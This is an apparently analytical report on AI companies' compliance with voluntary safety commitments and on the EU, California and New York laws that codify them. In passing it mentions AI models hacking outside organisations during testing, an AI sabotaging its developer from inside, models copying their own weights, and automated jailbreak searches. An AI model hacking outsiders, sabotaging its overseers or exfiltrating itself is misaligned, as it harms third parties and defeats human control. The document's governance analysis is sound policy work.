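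The Future of Life Institute's overall grades are a poor guide to whether companies have kept their Seoul promises, because they also cover matters such as privacy, watermarking and military contracts, and include credit for answering the institute's own survey. Small changes in score can also move a letter grade. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and got a C+. In 2026 it scored 2.28, which the new index lists as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

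Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though reviewers complained that its retreat from its promise to halt had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They seem to have given it more credit for detail, governance and outside review than they took away for the retreat. The other study does not show whether they were right, because it scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

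### Whether companies did what they promised

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of companies' conduct, and it covers the older White House commitments. It splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Each of the 16 companies got a point for an indicator only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

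The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had joined the commitments only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. Half of them make no models that produce either, so they got many of those points by default, but the other half still averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The lower figure fits the company scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three available points, and Google and Amazon got at most one each, so the companies earned at most 8 of 48 points, or about 17%.

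Companies also scored poorly on reporting by outsiders, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government, and no company met the indicator for helping citizens understand AI.

A company with a high score may already have been doing what it promised, so the score doesn't show that the promise changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better.

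Recent evidence of what companies have done is more limited. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress two years after the Seoul summit. Anthropic's entry is based on its own answer to the survey. OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Seoul text requires an assessment before deployment, so OpenAI may have breached it if internal use counts as deployment and the company had not first done adequate tests of its own.

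### What public documents leave out

The companies promised the White House that they would protect their model weights, but they did not promise to publish how. A company that gets a zero from Wang and colleagues may therefore have poor security, or it may just not have published its measures. Suppose that half of all companies guard their weights well, and that 30% of those, but none of the others, publish enough to earn a point. Of 100 companies, 85 would score zero, and 35 of those would have good security. A zero would then lower the chance that a company has good security only from 50% to 41%.

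High scores can also be misleading. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score of the twelve companies for treating risk. At the time, Anthropic's contractors were using Claude without the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, and nothing in the framework could have revealed this.

Some lapses come to light only because the company discloses them. When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of it:

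- It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It had swapped some placeholder tests of autonomy for others without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than minimal risk, which seems fair. They would not have shown up on any scorecard. But the elicitation gap was the only one that Anthropic addressed mainly by changing what staff did. For the others, it clarified or relaxed the policy, including by allowing six months between rounds of tests instead of three.

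Employees are also a likely source of news about broken commitments. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to tell its board about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

### Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a failure to follow through, because xAI's framework committed it to share such results. They add that Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded the limits in the February draft, and that the final version, published in August, no longer contained those limits. xAI had also replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It gave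 no clear justification for the changes.

xAI's best defence is that the February document was only a draft and did not yet bind the company when Grok 4 came out. But in that case xAI had no framework in force five months after the Seoul deadline. It either broke its framework or broke its promise to have one.

Google faced a milder complaint, that it published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. Google explained that it regarded the first release as experimental, which was a weak excuse because the public could already use the model. But Google DeepMind's framework doesn't promise to publish test results, so at most the company breached the looser promises to report publicly that it had made to the White House and at Seoul.

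Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% and Google DeepMind 25% on the criterion for public reporting of risks. The scores correctly reflect what the two frameworks promise, but xAI earned its score partly with a promise it had failed to keep.

Other accusations are too broad to check against any rule. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a researcher who left Anthropic accused it of "gambling with our lives". The company replied that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. Both could be right, since safeguards can be among the strongest in the industry and still be too weak.

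### The insider exclusion of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an unusually skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

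Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were a more likely route to a weapon than theft, and that so few employees could steal a model that they didn't affect the risk much. For automated research, the worry was that an AI system might sabotage the company from inside, which generally doesn't require stolen weights.

Anthropic is probably right about jailbreaks, but jailbreaks and weight theft are less separate than its argument suggests. A single employee who stole the weights could publish them, giving large numbers of people a model without safeguards.

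The timing is some evidence of evasion, but less than it seems. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in the 1,023 days between the first version and the ninth. If the dates were random, the chance of a revision in the eight days before any given event would be about 6%. But the dates aren't random, because staff who are about to certify that they meet a standard will read it closely, and may find a clause that they think is wrong or one that they can't meet. Honest corrections and evasions would therefore both tend to come at the last minute.

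The explanation itself is better evidence. It contains no new facts about insiders or weapons, so Anthropic could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it clarified which attackers the standard covered. Anthropic also didn't specify in the changelog whether it could have met the old standard. If it could have, the change made little practical difference, but if not, Anthropic relaxed a rule that was about to delay a product, and the public should have known that even if the relaxation was sensible.

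### Nine versions of one policy

The insider exclusion is one of many changes. Anthropic published four versions of its policy in the first 20 months and five more between February and July 2026:

| Version | What became stricter | What became looser |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version | – |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic must make a positive case that a model is well short of each threshold; new threshold for AI research | Less frequent tests; no fixed amount of elicitation; early signs of self-replication no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically |
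| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | – | More insiders excluded |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap | No unilateral promise to halt; the remaining promises to delay depend on competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | – | Research threshold clearly requires faster progress, not just more productive researchers |
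| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | – |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Effect unclear: new wording for the novel weapons threshold | – |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction | Narrower research threshold; at least 200 staff, rather than all with regular clearance, see the full Risk Reports |

A revision to a safety policy is more likely to reflect learning if it sometimes burdens the company. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did so by requiring a positive case that a model did not need stronger safeguards, which obliged Anthropic to add them to Claude Opus 4.

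Version 2.1 is harder to defend. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise less than two months before it activated ASL-3, when the promise would have required tests for ASL-4. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That reason is plausible, but outsiders can check whether tests exist far more easily than whether a company has reconsidered its thresholds.

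The April 2026 clarification is harder to judge. Anthropic said that readers could have taken the research threshold to mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity, and that it had always meant progress. The original wording, about fitting two years of progress into one, supports this. But the threshold would have been much easier to reach if it had referred to productivity. In Cotra's simple model of research, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only about 41%.

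Anthropic publishes a changelog for its safety policy, so readers can at least debate its revisions. In 2025 Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of about twice the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress with one that refers only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes and contrasted them with the long public explanation Anthropic gave for version 3.0 of its policy.

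In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objected that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. He concluded that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained.

### How Anthropic grades itself

Version 3.0 introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. Anthropic (2026) says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because it can't carry it out. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records how the first ones ended:

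| Goal | First target date | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how data retention affects safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Plan a highly isolated research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
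| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |

The result on the jailbreak goal is the most impressive. Anthropic had its automated system attempt the bounty's eight biology questions against three generations of classifiers, then compared the results with the bounty entries from April to September. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

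Winning 23 of 24 contests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the contests reuse the same questions and so are not independent. The stated purpose was also to stay ahead of government-backed attackers, and bounty hunters are a poor substitute for them. Mowshowitz says the British institute already finds more jailbreaks than the bounty does. A contest against its testers would therefore be harder. Anthropic plans to publish more details.

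Anthropic postponed the isolated-environment goal ten days before it was due, to put staff and money into broader security improvements. That may well have been a better use of them, but a company can describe almost any missed deadline as a change of priorities. The finished work also left out most of the physical security in the original plan.

The clearest shortfall concerns Claude's Constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company had promised to challenge its own arguments about alignment thoroughly, and admitted that it had done so less than it intended. It had also promised systematic checks of its training data. It ran them, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped doing them routinely. Stopping was reasonable if the data was clean, but the checks could also have found nothing because they failed to detect problems. Anthropic listed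 the goal as "retired", although it had missed at least one part of it.

Anthropic had already loosened the same goal in July, in a change it called a clarification. The first version gave it 90 days after an internal update to the Constitution to update the public text to match, but under the second, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If it rewrote the document on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 June, the deadline would move from the start of April to the end of August.

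Anthropic's roadmap understates what the company did on data retention. Anthropic had promised only a report, followed by either a new goal or an announcement that there wouldn't be one. It announced that there would be no new goal, which looked like a retreat. A month later, it launched Claude Fable 5 with 30-day storage of all traffic, a bigger step than the original goal had required.

Anthropic also tied the roadmap to its models' abilities. It expected to have met most of its goals by early 2027, the earliest it thought the models might dramatically speed up AI research. When it announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, it had completed the goals on jailbreaks and policy proposals and largely finished the security projects. It had retired the Constitution goal three weeks earlier, and its goals for automatically investigating attacks and for monitoring its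 own AI development were not due until January.

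## Commitments that have become law

A company that broke its own safety framework used to risk little beyond bad publicity. California has been able to fine the largest developers for doing so since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to make a developer take a model off the EU market since August 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws turn parts of the voluntary commitments into legal duties, but none sets a risk limit that applies to every company.

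In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the practical detail. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Companies that don't sign it have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign.

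California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. It and the Code take over different parts of what companies promised at Seoul:

| Promise at Seoul | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Give the full text to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator; publish a summary where this helps to assess or reduce the risk | Publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and security |
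| Set thresholds | Define measurable levels of capability for four named risks | Describe how the company defines and assesses them |
| Assess a model before deployment | Complete a full assessment and report it to the AI Office | Publish a summary of its assessments by the time of release |
| Hold back a model whose risk is too high | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable by the company's own criteria | Only if the company's framework promises this |
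| Explain changes to the framework | Keep a changelog with reasons | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |

The commitment to hold back a dangerous model still applies in the EU, but in California it applies only if a company has written it into its own framework. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise to halt, but as a signatory of the Code it is still committed to going ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

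### Proportionality in the EU Code

Under the Code's principle of proportionality, signatories recognise that the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks should be proportionate to those risks. The only consequence specified in the Code is for "the degree of scrutiny", especially the level of detail required in documentation and reporting. A more dangerous model needs a more detailed report, but the Code contains no scale for how much stronger the model's safeguards must be.

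Other principles favour stronger safeguards. Signatories accept that they will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something simpler. This is close to what HSE calls a technology-based criterion. The Code also defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose. This definition covers the first two parts of the legal proportionality test but omits the third, which is whether the burden is excessive. Elsewhere, the Code takes some account of people such as a biologist whose work a classifier blocks, by encouraging companies to develop targeted methods that leave beneficial abilities intact.

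The company itself defines acceptable risk. It must set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company outlines the mitigations it would need at each tier, estimates when its models will reach the next tier, and explains why this approach keeps the risk acceptable.

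"Measurable" is stricter than anything in the Seoul text. A threshold such as "significantly help" is not obviously measurable, so the AI Office would have grounds to ask a signatory for a better one. But a company could set a measurable tier far too high, and the Code specifies no number against which to correct it.

The company must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its ability, or users get round the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 60 on some test. If later versions usually gain 5 points and past tests have understated ability by about 8, the company should treat any model that scores above 47 as if it had reached the tier. Anthropic's first policy had a fixed sixfold margin. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and leaves the size to the company.

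The Code comes closest to setting a specific level of protection in its security requirements. Every signatory's security goal must cover outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, which is almost exactly the attacker in RAND's SL3. It must also cover insiders, who in the Code's examples include senior managers and a model that copies its own weights. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard would be hard to defend under that wording. Models are exempt if they are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain nothing by stealing them.

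### The lighter path for similar models

The Code applies proportionality most clearly where it reduces a company's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. The company first needs a reference model, which can be one that has been through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

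The new model then has to pass three tests for a given risk. The company must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from small increases that add no material risk. And the company must know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

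A company whose model qualifies does not have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release, update its report every six months or publish a summary. These exemptions are reasonable because repeating expensive work on a slightly cheaper version of an old model would achieve little.

Its first weakness is that models from before July 2025 can serve as references because of their age, without anyone having judged them safe under the Code. One of them is Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. A successor would need comparable safeguards to qualify, which partly addresses this weakness. The second weakness is that small increases can accumulate, because the company compares each model with its reference, and a model that completes the full assessment can become a reference in turn. Ten successive increases of 2%, each too small to matter,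 compound to about 22%.

### What the Commission can do

According to its help page for the Act, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand information, demand access to a model to test it, require mitigations, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

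The power to require mitigations matters most for proportionality. A company first decides how much protection its model needs, but the Commission can disagree and order more. HSE has a similar role in British workplaces. The Commission can also accept a company's offer to reduce a systemic risk and make it legally binding on that company, with whatever precision the two sides have negotiated.

The Commission calls technical discussions with companies its first tool of choice. It trusts signatories more than other companies, which can expect more requests for information. Its capacity is also limited. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

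### The first cases

The AI Office first used these powers over the summer's incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

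By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. It was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to start in December or January.

The Commission may not have the authority to act on the two incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and both happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law it interprets. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can act on a dangerous model only once it is a product, and the agents that worried Amodei most in 2026 were still in testing.

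### Who and what SB 53 covers

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework the bill requires has to cover only models above the 10²⁶ threshold, which excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026.

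A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
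- evade the control of its developer or user.

HSE's limit for major industrial accidents combines a number of deaths with a yearly frequency. California's law defines how severe the event must be but puts no number on "foreseeable and material", so a company still has to decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

The definition is strict about information available elsewhere. A developer can disregard such information only if people could find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so it cannot excuse a dangerous answer because a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The definition is loose on hacking, because the second item excludes attacks in which a human closely directs the model, however much the model contributes.

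### The duty to follow one's own framework

Each large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of the weights and the risks of internal use. A developer must describe how it applies mitigations based on its assessments, but the law sets no minimum for those mitigations. The law mentions proportionality only in its opening findings, in a sentence that imposes no duty. There the Legislature notes that safety will partly depend on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

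A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a covered model. If this rule had applied, xAI could not lawfully have released Grok 4 without a report, and Google could not have published its account three weeks late. The rule on framework changes is weaker, because a company may loosen its framework, release a model the next day and publish its reasons within 30 days. The timing of Anthropic's insider exclusion would therefore have been lawful.

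Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and about 0.0003% for one the size of Alphabet.

The Attorney General can enforce SB 53 only after learning of a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The law protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, and it forbids materially false statements about compliance unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

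### What the first year has shown

California chose this design after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He also commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for the state to check.

In November 2026, a group led by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reviewed the approach in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The group considers SB 53 a critical first step. They report that risks that were hypothetical when it passed have since been documented, such as models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. But they think basic questions remain open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework has to be. They want California to strengthen its evaluation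 capacity, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

SB 53 defines reportable incidents too narrowly. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but loss of control and theft of the weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The summer's hacks would probably not have qualified unless they had caused catastrophic harm or a model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under the EU Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules, so it should cover the hacks, which were the most informative accidents of its first year.

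Several of the Carnegie authors have since changed jobs. One now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves illustrate how few people there are to staff both AI companies and government, but they don't discredit the report.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, addresses this by copying California's law, which leaves companies to supply the missing specifics. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the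 two laws have identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and the same definition of catastrophic risk.

Penalties under New York's RAISE Act can be higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and companies have 72 hours to report an incident. These figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which describes the law before the March amendments.

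The more important difference is that New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. California's Legislature removed a similar power for the Attorney General before passing SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, and asked the Department of Technology for recommendations instead. If New York's office used its power to define how specific a framework must be, companies would probably write one framework to that standard for the whole country.

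### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

When a law penalizes companies for breaking their own safety frameworks, vague commitments carry less legal risk than precise ones. A careful company that promises to test every model every three months can be fined for missing a test, while a competitor that promises only to test models "regularly" will almost never be fined and can truthfully claim full compliance.

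The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the fine. Suppose a framework contains 40 promises that an outsider could check, the company breaks 5% of them in a year, the state discovers half of those breaches, and the average fine is $500,000. The expected cost is $500,000 a year. Cutting the framework to 4 such promises would save $450,000, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. California's fines are therefore too low to give companies much reason either to be vague or to comply. Bad publicity and investor lawsuits could matter more, and they also fall hardest on companies that made definite promises.

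The record so far is inconclusive. Anthropic turned many of its commitments into recommendations in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, and xAI dropped its numeric limits in June. Both changes fit the theory. But xAI had already replaced "would" with "may" in August 2025, before the law passed, and it published its numeric conditions in December, after it passed. Anthropic also gave other reasons for its change.

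Supporters of flexible laws reply that fixed rules would be worse. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in measures that don't work, because AI changes so fast, while waiting leaves society exposed. For example, SB 53's firmest technical number is its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and within about a year of the law's passage a leading company was building frontier models below it.

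This is a strong argument against writing technical numbers into a statute, but it doesn't justify leaving everything to the company. Procedural rules, such as a duty to confirm that safeguards run on every route into a model, go out of date slowly, and a regulator can update its rules faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The EU Code shows a middle course, in which the law requires measurable tiers and a safety margin, the company proposes the numbers, and a regulator can reject them. This gives companies much less reason to be vague, if the regulator has enough staff and is willing to use its powers. California has so far relied more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do.

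### The federal bills

State laws and bills are converging on published safety frameworks, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes, but no federal law yet requires one. Three major proposals were before members of Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model, so companies would no longer make the final decision on whether their safeguards were adequate. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would still set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require a company to win the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for harm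 that their models' unintended actions cause to others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three would override stronger state laws.
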